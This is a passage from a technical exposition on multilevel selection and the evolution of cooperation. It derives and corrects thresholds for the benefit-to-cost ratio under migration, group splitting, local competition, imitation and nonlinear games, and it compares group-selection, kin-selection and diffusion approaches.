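All the fixation probabilities so far are approximations for small w. Traulsen and colleagues remove this restriction by making fitness an exponential function of payoff, e^(β × payoff), where β measures the strength of selection in place of w. For small β, this gives the same results as before. For any β, the ratio of the two fixation probabilities in the donation game is

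ρ(cooperator)/ρ(defector) = exp{β[(m − 2)(b − c) − nc]}.

The ratio is greater than 1 if b/c exceeds 1 + n/(m − 2), so the threshold still shows which type is more likely to take over, however strong selection is. It no longer shows whether a lone cooperator beats the neutral benchmark. For ten groups of ten with b = 5 and c = 1, where that benchmark is 1 percent, the formulas give:

| Strength of selection, β | Lone cooperator takes over | Lone defector takes over | Ratio |
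|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.11% | 0.89% | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.51% | 0.17% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.94% | 0.012% | 81 |
| 1 | about 6 in 10 million | about 2 in 10 quadrillion | 3.6 billion |

Increasing the strength of selection first helps a lone cooperator, then hurts it. At β = 1, a cooperative group would have a 98 percent chance of taking over the population, but a lone cooperator almost never takes over its group. A lone defector takes over its group about 79 percent of the time, but that group then has practically no chance against nine cooperative ones.

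Under strong selection, comparing the two types is therefore the more useful test, as Traulsen and colleagues recommend. They add that either type may need a great many mutants before one takes over. In the last row of the table, a population of defectors would produce about 1.6 million cooperative mutants, on average, before one took over. If a population produces far fewer than that, cooperation is unlikely to take over, even with a ratio of several billion in its favour.

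The exponential version also makes the result less dependent on the Moran process. Traulsen and colleagues show that, within a group, the exponential version has the same fixation probabilities as a common model of imitation, in which an individual compares its payoff with another's and is more likely to copy the other if the other's payoff is higher. The within-group part of the calculation therefore applies to copied habits as well as inherited traits, but the between-group part still requires whole groups to replace one another.

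### Groups made up of groups

Traulsen and Nowak also extend their model to more than two levels of selection. With three levels, for example, villages of n people belong to districts of m villages each, and there are k districts. Villages replace other villages in their own district, and occasionally a whole district splits and replaces another. If splitting is so rare that villages and districts each become uniform before they split, a lone cooperator's descendants have to take over their village, then their district, and then the whole population.

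The contest inside the village is the same as before. The village then has to replace m − 1 others in its district, and the district has to replace k − 1 others. Cooperators have an advantage of b − c at each of these replacements, so their total gain is (m − 1 + k − 1)(b − c). Setting this against the loss of (n − 1)c + b inside the village gives

b/c > 1 + n/(m + k − 3).

With a single district (k = 1), this reduces to the two-level formula. Each further level adds its number of competing units, minus one, to the denominator.

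This formula adds the number of villages per district to the number of districts instead of multiplying them, so a population with several levels is less favourable to cooperation than its total number of groups suggests. If 120 people live in 20 villages of six and all the villages compete directly, the threshold is 1.33. If the villages are grouped into five districts of four, the threshold is 2. A cooperative village then has to replace three neighbours, and its district has to replace four others, which makes seven replacements instead of 19. Still, the threshold would be 9 if the five districts were not divided into villages and each was a single group of 24.

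Subdividing groups can make cooperation possible even when only two groups compete at the top level. With two undivided groups of 60, no b/c ratio is high enough for selection to favour cooperation. If each group consists of two villages of 30, selection favours cooperation once b/c exceeds 31. The threshold would be lower, at 16, if the four villages competed directly.

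## Correcting the threshold when its assumptions fail

The threshold 1 + n/(m − 2) holds if groups rarely split, exchange no members, respond to payoffs as strongly as individuals do and compete equally with all other groups. Whole groups must also replace one another, and each individual must either always cooperate or never do so. Few real populations meet all these conditions. When one fails, researchers can usually tell which way the threshold moves, and often how far, by counting births, migrants or contests between groups.

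### Groups that split quickly

The easiest way to check whether splitting is rare is to look at groups as they split. If many still contain both cooperators and defectors, the formula overestimates the threshold. In Traulsen and Nowak's 2006 simulations, cooperation could evolve with only two groups when splitting was frequent, although the formula gives no threshold for two groups.

Defectors outcompete cooperators within a group only while it contains both types. If splits are rare, a group becomes uniform only through births and deaths, and defectors have the advantage at every birth. A random split also makes groups more uniform, but it favours neither type.

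A slightly simpler model shows how much this matters. Suppose every group keeps n members, and a new group consists of n random draws from the parent group, with repeats allowed. On average, founding a group this way makes it as much more uniform as n/2 births would. If a group has B births for each time it reproduces, cooperators' losses inside groups shrink by a factor of F = 1 + n/(2B), while their gains between groups stay the same. Under weak selection, a lone cooperator then does better than a neutral individual if

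b/c > 1 + n/(F(m − 1) − 1).

When B is very large, F is 1 and the original threshold returns. For groups of ten, the thresholds are:

| Births per group reproduction, B | 2 groups | 3 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many | none | 11 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 201 | 10.1 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 21 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 11 | 4.3 | 1.59 |

The correction is small with ten groups unless groups reproduce very quickly, but with two groups it determines whether cooperation is possible. When a real group splits, both halves differ from the parent and then regrow from fewer members, so the threshold probably falls further than in the table. But if a group produces an exact copy of itself, F remains 1 and rapid reproduction doesn't help cooperators.

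In *Multilevel selection in multitype populations*, De Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen (2026) observed this sorting in simulated groups of many microbial types. Uniform groups were more common when groups split every time they outgrew their limit than when splitting was rare, even though frequent splitting left types no time to take over a group before it split.

### Migrants between groups

Migration raises the threshold. A defector that moves into a cooperative group has a better than average chance of taking it over, while a cooperator that moves into a group of defectors has a worse one. Traulsen and Nowak found that, if there are many large groups and splitting is rare, cooperation needs

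b/c > 1 + z + n/m,

where z is the average number of migrants that a group sends out in its lifetime. For 50 groups of ten, a single migrant per lifetime raises the threshold from 1.2 to 2.2. More groups reduce only the last term, so no number of groups can bring the threshold below 1 + z. If the benefit is three times the cost, for example, cooperation can withstand fewer than two migrants per group lifetime.

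Estimating z requires counting every route by which a behaviour enters another group. For example, people may adopt a habit from another village without anyone moving. Migrants don't count if they leave no descendants for reasons unrelated to the game, or if nobody could ever imitate them.

### Groups that respond more or less strongly than individuals

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, payoffs affect the reproduction of individuals and groups equally. Where groups reproduce through a separate process, such as conquest, payoffs may affect groups much more or much less than individuals. Cooney and colleagues therefore use two strengths of selection, w_I for individuals and w_G for groups, and define W = w_G/w_I. If a payoff advantage of 1 makes an individual 1 percent more likely to reproduce and a group 3 percent more likely, W is 3.

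Their finite model assumes that a cooperator shares in its own gift, so a defector is always ahead by exactly c inside a group. The ratio of a lone cooperator's chance of taking over to a lone defector's is then a product of two parts. Inside a group, there are n − 1 steps from one cooperator to n, and each contributes a factor of e^(−w_I × c). Between groups, there are m − 1 steps, and each contributes e^(w_G × (b − c)). The cooperator has the better chance if the exponents add up to more than zero:

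w_G(m − 1)(b − c) > w_I(n − 1)c.

Dividing by w_I(m − 1)c gives

b/c > 1 + (n − 1)/(W(m − 1)),

which is about 1 + n/(Wm) when groups are large and numerous. In effect, n/m is divided by W. A population whose groups respond three times as strongly as individuals has about the same threshold as one with three times as many groups. The continuum model uses λ for the same comparison.

With few groups, it again matters whether cooperators receive any of their own help. If they don't, as in the original donation game, the threshold is 1 + n/(W(m − 1) − 1). For ten groups of ten, the threshold is 2.25 if W is 1, but falls to 1.38 if W is 3 and rises to 3.86 if W is one half. If W is one tenth, no ratio is high enough. If W is 3, two groups of ten can support cooperation at a ratio above 6. If groups also split quickly, F(m − 1) becomes WF(m − 1).

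For a known b/c, the same condition gives how strongly groups must respond. In the version with a shared gift, W must exceed [(n − 1)/(m − 1)]/(b/c − 1). Ten groups of ten need a W above 0.5 if b/c is 3, but above 10 if b/c is 1.1. Cooney and colleagues point out that the required W grows without limit as cooperative groups lose their advantage over groups of defectors.

Estimating W requires measuring how much a group's chances of survival change with its members' payoffs. Fierce competition between groups is easily mistaken for a high W, but if the outcome depends mostly on weather, location or luck, payoffs have little influence on which groups survive.

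### Groups that compete with their neighbours

The threshold assumes that any group can replace any other. But villages and animal colonies more often displace neighboring groups, which may share their ancestry. A successful cooperative group then often replaces another cooperative group, which doesn't make cooperation more common. Akdeniz and van Veelen call this the cancellation effect at the group level, after a similar effect among individuals.

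David Sloan Wilson and two colleagues, and independently Peter Taylor, discovered the individual version in 1992. If offspring stay nearby, an individual's relatives are also its competitors. When help and competition are equally local, helping a relative to breed just displaces other relatives, so no benefit is large enough to favour costly help. Until then, biologists had mostly assumed that cooperation could evolve wherever relatives tended to meet.

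*Super-additive cooperation* illustrates the group version with a cooperative group that defeats an uncooperative one and replaces it with a daughter group. Parent and daughter will probably both win if they next meet unrelated groups, but neither has an advantage if they meet each other. According to the paper, nearly all multilevel models assume the first case, though early human groups probably didn't roam freely in search of new opponents.

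Akdeniz and van Veelen measure the effect in a model with m groups arranged in a circle. At each step, either an individual replaces another in its own group, two members of neighbouring groups trade places, or a group produces an exact copy of itself. Cooperating reduces an individual's reproduction in proportion to c and raises its group's in proportion to b. Nobody receives b personally, so the threshold for b/c can be below 1. The researchers compare two rules for where the copy goes. Under local competition, it replaces one of the two neighbouring groups. Under global competition, any group may disappear, and the groups in between shift to make room.

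With 50 groups of ten, and individuals equally likely to die through replacement within their group or replacement of the whole group, the threshold without migration is about 0.18 under both global and local competition. If one event in ten is an exchange of members between neighbouring groups, the threshold rises to about 0.5 under global competition and about 2 under local competition. The required benefit is therefore four times as large under local competition, even though a group exchanges only two or three members in its lifetime.

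The effect disappears without migration because groups are then nearly always uniform. When one cooperative group replaces another, the population doesn't change. Only replacements at the border between cooperative and uncooperative groups matter, and cooperative groups have the same advantage there under either rule. Local competition therefore slows the process but doesn't change which type is likely to take over. With migration, the delay hurts cooperation because defectors keep entering cooperative groups and spreading inside them.

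At the other extreme, if migration constantly mixes the whole population, neighbouring groups are no more alike than distant ones, and the effect disappears again. It also disappears with two or three groups, since every group is then next to every other. With four or more groups and any ordinary amount of migration, Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that the threshold is always higher under local competition. Most real populations probably lie between their two rules, so it would be useful to find out whether winning groups mostly replace related or unrelated groups.

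Cancellation inside groups also affects competition between groups, so a close-knit network within a group doesn't necessarily help cooperation. Suppose each member interacts with only k others in its group, and its offspring replace one of those k at random. By Cooney and colleagues' continuum formula for the donation game, between-group selection must then be k/(k − 2) times as strong as it would need to be if everyone in the group interacted with everyone else. That is three times as strong with three neighbours and 25 percent stronger with ten.

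### Groups that help their neighbours

Ispolatov and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their simulations, cooperation disappears if groups interact at random, but can persist if they interact and compete with their neighbours. The conclusions differ mainly because cooperation has a different effect on the group in these simulations.

In the 2026 model, cooperation benefits neighbouring groups, whereas in Akdeniz and van Veelen's model it benefits the cooperators' own group. Each individual has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and a group's level is the average of its members' levels. Each group plays a prisoner's dilemma with its two neighbours, in which it loses C times its own level and gains B times the average level of its neighbours. Cooperation therefore puts both the individual and the group at a disadvantage. When neighbouring groups resemble each other,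 cooperative groups get help from other cooperative groups, which they could not get in a well-mixed population.

Whether that is enough depends on which neighbour a successful group replaces. Ispolatov and colleagues mostly use B = 2.5 and C = 1. Suppose a row of fully cooperative groups borders a row of groups that don't cooperate at all, and a group that splits always replaces its worst-performing neighbour:

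| Group that splits | Its payoff | Group it replaces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, away from the border | 1.5 | Another cooperative group | No change |
| Cooperative, at the border | 0.25 | The uncooperative group across the border | Cooperation advances |
| Uncooperative, at the border | 1.25 | The uncooperative group behind it | No change |
| Uncooperative, away from the border | 0 | Another uncooperative group | No change |

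The uncooperative group at the border does well because it receives help from across the border. The group behind it receives none and is the easiest to displace, so uncooperative groups replace one another while cooperative groups advance.

If the group that splits replaces a random neighbour instead, this protection disappears. The uncooperative group at the border has a payoff of 1.25 and the cooperative group facing it has 0.25, so the uncooperative group splits more often and its side advances. In the simulations of 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals, cooperation declined under this rule even without selection inside groups.

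The same distinction matters if a group first dies and a neighbour then fills the gap. Cooperation can persist if the better-performing neighbour fills it, but not if a random neighbour does. Success across the whole population matters less, since cooperation can persist even if the first group to split or die is chosen at random, as long as payoffs decide the contest among its neighbours.

The result also holds when groups are arranged on a square grid instead of in a circle. With 2,500 groups and B raised to 4.5, the average level of cooperation settled at 0.59. It fell to 0.51 when within-group selection was twice as strong.

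Groups in the 2026 model also split randomly instead of copying themselves, and they don't exchange individual migrants. But the most important difference between the two models seems to be who benefits from cooperation. When cooperation makes a group stronger against its neighbours, local competition wastes some of that strength, whereas cooperation that makes the neighbours stronger needs some spatial structure to survive at all. So it would be a mistake to use the 2026 result to lower a threshold for cooperation that benefits only the cooperators' own group.

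### Individuals who copy outsiders

In human populations, a successful practice often spreads without one group replacing another. People copy outsiders who are doing well and perhaps pass the behaviour on to their own group. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) models this process. In the model, individuals usually imitate members of their own group but occasionally imitate an outsider, and they are more likely to copy someone with a higher payoff.

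This change is very costly to unconditional cooperators. When whole groups replace one another, cooperators have to overcome the defectors in only one group. When individuals copy outsiders, each new group starts with one cooperator among n − 1 defectors, and the contest inside the group begins again. If payoffs matter W times as much when copying outsiders as when copying group members, Murase and colleagues' general condition becomes, for the donation game,

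b/c > 1 + n/(W(m − 1)/m − 1).

The term m − 1 from the previous formula becomes (m − 1)/m, which can never exceed 1. If people judge outsiders and insiders the same way, W is 1 and no benefit is large enough for cooperation to evolve. With W = 3, ten groups of ten need a ratio of 6.9, compared with 1.38 if whole groups replace one another. Increasing the number of groups to 100 would only reduce the required ratio from 6.9 to 6.1.

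The formulas for group replacement may therefore apply when a whole group adopts a successful practice at once, perhaps because its leaders impose a rule, but not when one member adopts it and the others continue as before.

### Cooperators who respond to their partners

Murase and colleagues mainly study repeated games, in which players can respond to what they and their partner did in the last round. If players always respond to the same outcome in the same way, apart from occasional errors, there are 16 possible strategies. With so many strategies, a single threshold for b/c no longer describes when cooperation evolves.

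Their most striking result comes from dividing 120 players into groups of different sizes, with the cost fixed at 1. Dividing them increases cooperation when the benefit is 1.5 but reduces it when the benefit is 3. When the benefit is 6, nearly everyone cooperates whatever the size of the groups.

At a benefit of 3, an undivided population nearly always settles on win-stay, lose-shift. A player with this strategy repeats its last move if its partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. Two such players earn 2 each per round. The most dangerous invader cooperates only after both players have defected, and it earns 5/3 against a win-stay, lose-shift player, who earns 1/3.

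In a group of 120, the invader does worse than the others, because they earn nearly 2 from one another. In a group of two, its only partner is the player it exploits, so it has by far the higher payoff and that player is likely to copy it. Unconditional defectors can then displace the invader. Small groups thus favor players who do better than their partner, even if both end up worse off than they could have been. When the benefit is above 5, the payoff from cooperation is high enough that win-stay, lose-shift has the advantage over this invader in divided populations too.

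At a benefit of 1.5, the difficulty is instead getting cooperation started among defectors. A lone tit-for-tat player takes over from unconditional defectors with a probability of 0.18 in an undivided population and about one half in groups of two. In a pair, a tit-for-tat player earns as much as a defector, so each is equally likely to copy the other. Once both play tit-for-tat, they earn more than pairs of defectors, and outsiders copy them. More cooperative strategies can then follow.

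The number of groups matters less than in the basic formula. In groups of two, cooperation increased with the number of groups but then levelled off. In groups of 32, the number of groups made little difference.

The results also depend on how often people try new strategies. In the results so far, each new strategy either spread to everyone or disappeared before anybody tried another. If people experiment more often, different groups can use different strategies for a long time. With 100 groups of two, and one experiment for every 99 chances to copy an outsider, about half of all moves were cooperative, almost regardless of the benefit of cooperation. In a single group of 200, cooperation ranged from almost none at low benefits to nearly complete at higher ones. Small groups may therefore preserve some cooperation when the benefit is low but prevent full cooperation when it is high. But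 once experiments were about ten times as common, cooperation in the small groups began to fall.

If people remember how others treated them, smaller groups may not be better for cooperation. To find out, researchers have to identify the strategies people use, then compare them within and between groups.

### Populations with many types

Many populations don't divide neatly into cooperators and defectors. A gut bacterium, for example, may help one species and harm another. De Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen simulate 1,000 types that receive random payoffs from interacting with one another, in groups that split when they exceed a maximum size. An immigrant arrives from outside in one step in ten, so types that have died out can return.

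This approach classifies each pair of types that share a group by what would happen if only those two were present, instead of measuring cooperation. One type may always displace the other, the two may coexist, or whichever is more common may win. Among random pairs, one type would always displace the other in about half, and each of the other two outcomes would occur in about a quarter.

When a population of up to 120 individuals was divided into more groups, fewer pairs of types could coexist, and there were more pairs in which the more common type wins. Types that do well among their own kind also became more abundant. Cooperators have a similar advantage in the basic model, since a nearly uniform group grows quickly only if its members do well together.

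The effect of adding groups of 20 levelled off after a few groups. Immigration may be part of the reason. When splitting is rare in these simulations, a full group receives about 100 immigrants before it splits, and adding groups does not reduce that number.

With six groups, pairs in which the more common type wins were most frequent at intermediate group sizes, whereas the basic threshold always rises with group size n. In small groups, a single immigrant immediately makes up a large share of the group, and random splits can greatly change the group's composition. In large groups, a type's success among its own kind was less closely linked to its abundance. These simulations don't measure the basic threshold, but they are a reason to check the effect of group size separately when there are many types and frequent immigration.

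## Checking the threshold with other methods

Two other methods also give a threshold for cooperation. Kin selection theory is based on how much more likely cooperators are than defectors to have cooperators around them. Diffusion theory uses a differential equation to describe the spread of cooperators across many groups. If all the methods describe the same population, they should give the same threshold, so a disagreement points to a mistake or to an assumption used in only one of them.

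### Relatedness

When Hamilton founded kin selection theory in 1964, he measured relatedness by the chance that a relative carries a copy of the same gene, which is one half for full siblings. Van Veelen (2009), in *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation*, defines relatedness without reference to ancestry. Relatedness, r, is the probability that a random groupmate of a cooperator is a cooperator, minus the probability that a random groupmate of a defector is a cooperator. It is 1 if every group contains only cooperators or only defectors, about 0 if a large population forms groups at random, and −1/(n − 1) if every group of n has exactly the same mix.

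In the donation game, r × b is how much more help the average cooperator receives than the average defector. Cooperators also pay c, so they do better on average if

r × b > c,

which is Hamilton's rule. The threshold for b/c is therefore 1/r.

In Sober and Wilson's two groups of 100, with 20 and 80 cooperators, the probability that a groupmate is a cooperator is 67.7 percent for a cooperator and 32.3 percent for a defector. Relatedness is the difference between these probabilities, 0.354, even though the groupmates need not be family. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperators should average 5 × 0.354 − 1 = 0.77 more offspring than defectors. The group-by-group calculation gave 12.38 offspring for cooperators and 11.62 for defectors, which is the same difference apart from rounding.

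### Recovering the formula from kin selection

Traulsen and Nowak doubted that kin selection theory could easily produce their threshold, and challenged its supporters to try. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) derived it from the same assumptions in *Group selection and kin selection*. They split the effect of cooperating on the fixation probability into two parts. While a cooperator's descendants are taking over their first group, only the effect on the cooperator's own reproduction counts, and it is negative. In the later contest between groups, the benefit to groupmates also counts, multiplied by relatedness, which is 1 because groups become uniform before they split. Adding the two parts gives b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2).

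With r = 1, Hamilton's rule requires only that the benefit exceed the cost. This is the condition for a cooperative group to do well against other groups. It leaves out the losses in the first group, so not every benefit above the cost is enough.

Lehmann and colleagues then changed the life cycle so that all adults reproduce at the same time and then die, and their young form new groups of n. More fertile groups produce more daughter groups, which compete for the m places. Groups are often still mixed when they reproduce, so relatedness is below 1.

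Without migration, the number of generations since two individuals last shared an ancestor is enough to work out relatedness under weak selection. Take ten groups of ten:

- Two members of the same group have the same parent with a probability of one tenth, so their last common ancestor lived 10 generations ago on average.
- For two members of different groups, it takes 10 generations on average to reach a shared parent group and another 9 to reach a shared ancestor, which makes 19.
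- For two random draws from the whole population, which may pick the same individual twice, the average is 18.

Relatedness, r, is the fraction by which groupmates are closer than random draws, (18 − 10)/18 = 0.44. The threshold is 1/r = 18/8 = 2.25, the same as in the splitting model. For any n and m, the same calculation gives r = (m − 2)/(m + n − 2), so the threshold is 1/r = 1 + n/(m − 2).

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that fast splitting lowers the threshold, even though every group here reproduces in every generation. In the earlier correction, a split sorted individuals at random, in addition to the sorting through births and deaths. Here individuals reproduce only by joining daughter groups, so defectors have their usual advantage each time sorting happens. The threshold depends on how much sorting takes place without selection inside groups, and the frequency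 of splitting alone doesn't determine that.

Migration also affects the threshold differently. When there are many groups, Lehmann and colleagues find a threshold of 1 + n/m plus an "effective number of migrants", which in this life cycle is twice the number that leave a group per generation. The number is doubled because two groupmates lose their shared ancestry if either has moved. If half a migrant leaves each group per generation on average, the threshold rises by 1.

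They expect the same formula to hold for many other life cycles, including those in which groups die out and colonists refill the sites, as long as groups compete at random with other groups. Only the effective number of migrants would change. The formula does not hold if individuals compete with their own neighbours for places, because the cancellation effect among individuals then removes some or all of the benefit.

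Lehmann and colleagues conclude that group selection and kin selection are one process, and that treating them as two only causes confusion. Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, notes that many experts now regard the two views as mathematically equivalent. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, still list this equivalence as disputed. For the donation game, at least, the threshold is the same whether the process is called group selection or kin selection.

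### Diffusion theory

In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed a diffusion model for infinitely many groups of limited size. Let φ(x, t) be the density of groups in which a share x of the members cooperates at time t, and let x̄ be the average share. For individuals with one copy of each gene, the model without mutation is

∂φ/∂t = (1/2n) ∂²[x(1 − x)φ]/∂x² + ∂{[s·x(1 − x) + M(x − x̄)]φ}/∂x + g(x − x̄)φ.

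The first term is drift, which makes groups more different from one another. In the second term, s is the cooperators' disadvantage inside a group and M is the fraction of members that migrants replace in each generation. Selection inside groups moves every mixed group towards defection, while migration moves every group towards the average. The last term makes groups with more cooperators than average multiply, and g measures how strongly. Since x̄ depends on φ, it isn't obvious that such an equation has a solution. *Existence and uniqueness of solutions for a diffusion model of intergroup selection* (Shimakura, 1985) proved that it does, and that there is only one under a stronger assumption.

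There is no need to solve the equation to get a threshold. Drift and migration don't change the average share of cooperators in the whole population, so only the two kinds of selection matter. Between-group selection raises the average in proportion to the variation between groups, and within-group selection lowers it in proportion to the variation inside them. If selection is weak, the balance between drift and migration puts a fraction F = 1/(1 + 2nM) of all variation between groups and the rest inside. Cooperators therefore increase if gF > s(1 − F), or

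g > 2nM × s.

In Kimura's own version, each individual has two copies of each gene, which changes 2n to 4n. In the donation game with large groups, g is proportional to b − c and s to c, so the condition becomes b/c > 1 + 2nM. For groups of 100 in which migrants replace 1 percent of the members per generation, b/c must exceed 3.

This is the formula of Lehmann and colleagues without n/m, which is zero when there are infinitely many groups. Kimura's model is therefore a good check on the migration term, but it can't be used to tell whether a population has enough groups. It also assumes that a successful group multiplies without mixing its members with those of other groups. In 1978 Slatkin and Wade compared filling empty sites with founders from one parent group and with founders from a pool to which all groups contribute. Using a common pool removes much of the difference between groups,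 so the condition would overstate how easily cooperation evolves in that case.

Egbert Leigh's *When does the good of the group override the advantage of the individual?*, also from 1983, compares heritable variation in fitness between groups with the variation within them. If selection is about equally strong at both levels, the variation between groups must be larger for the good of the group to prevail. Leigh concludes that this requires groups to exchange fewer than one successful migrant per group lifetime and each group to descend from a single parent group. The longer groups last, the fewer migrants they can exchange in each generation. For example, groups of ten that last 20 generations can replace at most one member in 200 with migrants per generation.

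Comparing variation is not the same as comparing n with m, but the two agree. Equal strength at both levels means b − c = c, so the benefit is twice the cost. Traulsen and Nowak's condition with migration, b/c > 1 + z + n/m, then becomes

z + n/m < 1.

With very many groups, only Leigh's limit of one migrant per lifetime remains. Without migration, there must be more groups than members in each group. When both terms matter, each limit becomes stricter: with half a migrant per lifetime, a population needs more than twice as many groups as a group has members. (For small numbers, the exact formula without migration requires m to exceed n + 2.)

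### When relatedness is not enough

Hamilton's rule works for the donation game because each act of help has the same benefit and cost, whatever the others do. Games with this property are called linear. Van Veelen proves that the rule always gives the right direction of selection in linear public goods games, for any distribution of cooperators over groups. The proof relies on linearity, and in nonlinear games the rule can fail even for groups of two.

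In one of his examples, two cooperators get 2.5 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If almost everyone cooperates and relatedness is 0.22, defectors spread. A rare defector meets another defector 22 percent of the time and a cooperator 78 percent of the time, so it gets 0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × 3 = 2.56 on average, more than the cooperators' 2.5. A simpler calculation wrongly suggests that cooperation is safe. A cooperator appears to raise its partner's payoff by 2.5 (from 0 to 2.5) and lower its own by 0.5 (from 3 to 2.5), and 0.22 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.05, which is positive.

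The calculation was wrong for pairs of defectors. If the effects of two defections added up, each defector would get 2.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 = 0.5, but in this game each gets 1. Weak selection doesn't remove the error, because it shrinks all the payoffs by the same factor without changing their signs.

This game also has more than one threshold for relatedness, r. Rare cooperators spread only if r is above 0.4, while common ones resist defectors if r is above 0.25. Between these values, the outcome depends on which type is common at the start.

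With three or more players, relatedness can leave out information that decides the outcome. Van Veelen uses a stag hunt, in which cooperators get 1 each if all three members cooperate and −1 otherwise, while defectors always get 0. Two populations can then look identical in both their share of cooperators and their relatedness:

| Cooperators in the group | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
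| 0 | 20% of groups | 10% of groups |
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |
| Cooperators' share | 50% | 50% |
| Relatedness | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cooperators' average payoff | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Selection works against cooperators in A and for them in B. The outcome depends on the probability that both of a cooperator's groupmates cooperate, which is 40 percent in A and 60 percent in B.

Van Veelen, Shishi Luo and Burton Simon took the objection further in *A simple model of group selection that cannot be analyzed with inclusive fitness* (2014). Inclusive fitness is Hamilton's sum of an act's effects on the actor and on others, weighted by relatedness. They argue that inclusive fitness could predict their model's outcome only if the definition of relatedness changed whenever the parameters did. They also argue that a partial differential equation can describe how their population changes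 over time, but inclusive fitness cannot.

Kin-selection theorists, including Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild in 2011, answer such objections by keeping the definition of relatedness and redefining b and c as the average effects of cooperating in the actual population, estimated by regression. This fixes the example with pairs. When relatedness is 0.22 and almost everyone cooperates, the regression gives b = 2.41 and c = 0.59, so r × b − c is −0.06, which matches the difference between 2.50 and 2.56. But when cooperators are rare, the same game gives b = 2.09 and c = 0.91.

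Under this reply, Hamilton's rule remains true but loses most of its convenience. Once b and c depend on who meets whom, we need the full payoffs and the full distribution of groups to calculate them, and those are already enough to find the direction of selection without the rule.

### Relatives who are unevenly spread

*Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2012) shows how much the distribution matters. Its two-level Fisher–Wright model has far more groups than members per group. Each new group descends from a group in the previous generation, and groups with higher average fitness are more likely to be chosen as parents. The new group's n members descend from individuals in the parent group, again in proportion to fitness. Finally, a fixed fraction of all individuals moves to random groups.

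Members play a public goods game over many rounds. Each contribution costs the giver 1 and produces a benefit of 3, which the other members share. Defectors never contribute. Cooperators contribute in the first round and continue only if at least a third of the group contributed in the previous round, the share at which contributors break even. The rule is still altruistic, since each cooperator would do better as a defector if the others' types stayed the same.

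For large groups and weak selection, their condition gives these thresholds for rare cooperators to spread:

| Rounds per lifetime | Relatedness needed | Migrants per group and generation at that relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 18% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 11% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 6.4 |

With one round, the game is linear and the result is Hamilton's rule. With more rounds, cooperation can evolve with several times as much migration. Schonmann and colleagues blame the field's focus on linear games for the common belief that altruism needs small groups and almost no migration. They trace this belief to Kimura and Leigh, among others.

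Cooperators can spread at such low relatedness because relatives cluster by chance. The share of relatives varies widely from group to group, even when groups are large, and follows a beta distribution with a long upper tail. Suppose relatedness is 11 percent and there are 100 rounds. If relatives were evenly spread, a rare cooperator would find about 11 percent cooperators in every large group, stop cooperating after one round and lose 0.67. With the actual distribution, about 4 percent of cooperators live in groups where at least a third of the members are relatives. They gain in each of the 99 later rounds, which adds 0.82 to the average cooperator's payoff and more than covers the loss. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had earlier concluded that cooperation could not spread in large groups because they treated the number of relatives as the result of independent coin tosses, which almost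 rules out such clusters.

The condition shows only that rare cooperators increase when the number of groups is practically unlimited. It does not show whether they take over, or what happens in a population of five or ten groups, where a cluster that occurs in a few percent of groups may never appear. The highest figures also depend on cooperators giving up after a single failed round. If they typically stop only after ten failures, 1,000 rounds count as only 100.

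### Choosing a method

The dispute matters for finding the right threshold if groups are mixed and payoffs are not linear. If each additional cooperator adds the same benefit at the same cost, however many cooperators the group already has, then relatedness, fixation probabilities and diffusion theory all give valid thresholds, and the choice can depend on the available data. Genetic samples give relatedness directly, while counts of groups and members suit the formula with n and m.

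If a hunt needs at least five people, or a vaccine stops an epidemic only above some level of coverage, calculating the threshold requires the share of groups with each number of cooperators and the payoffs for each number, not just the average relatedness. Two populations with the same relatedness may therefore have different thresholds.

Rare splitting makes this problem smaller. In uniform groups, a cooperator's groupmates are all cooperators, so there are no hidden differences in how cooperators are distributed, and competition between these groups depends only on their payoffs. Nonlinear payoffs still affect the takeover of the first group, but the Moran calculation can use the actual payoff at each step.

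## Finding how much cooperation survives when groups are very many

In the formulas with n and m, one type takes over each group and later the whole population. But in a population of thousands of groups with thousands of members each, groups may reproduce many times before either type takes over, so many of them stay mixed. It is then more useful to find the share of cooperators that the population keeps in the long run, which the continuum model gives for infinitely many, infinitely large groups. Shishi Luo introduced this model in 2014 for individuals with a fixed advantage, and later worked out its long-run behaviour with Jonathan Mattingly. Daniel Cooney added payoffs from games in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2018). Cooney and Mori proved the main results in general form in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*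 (2022).

### From births and deaths to one equation

The model starts with m groups of n members. Inside each group, individuals follow a Moran process and reproduce at a rate of 1 + w_I × payoff. Each group copies itself at a rate of Λ(1 + w_G × G), where G is its members' average payoff, and the copy replaces a random group. The new quantity, Λ, measures how often groups reproduce compared with individuals.

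The next step is to let the number of groups grow without limit, and then their size. With infinitely many groups, random changes in individual groups average out, so the share of groups with, say, exactly three cooperators changes predictably. Chance births and deaths still make groups drift apart, but this drift fades as the groups grow. In a group of n individuals with a share x of cooperators, the variance of the random changes in x is about 2x(1 − x)/n per unit of time. This goes to zero as n grows, while the average effect of selection stays the same.

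Cooney and Mori let both the number of groups and their size go to infinity without specifying an order. But the long-run result depends on having infinitely many groups. Suppose there were only 1,000 groups, all infinitely large and each with some defectors. Even the most cooperative group would keep losing cooperators, and no better group could replace it, so cooperation would eventually disappear.

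Let f(x, t) be the density of groups with a share x of cooperators at time t. Let s(x) be the amount by which a defector's payoff exceeds a cooperator's in such a group, G(x) the group's average payoff, and Ḡ the average payoff in the whole population. Then

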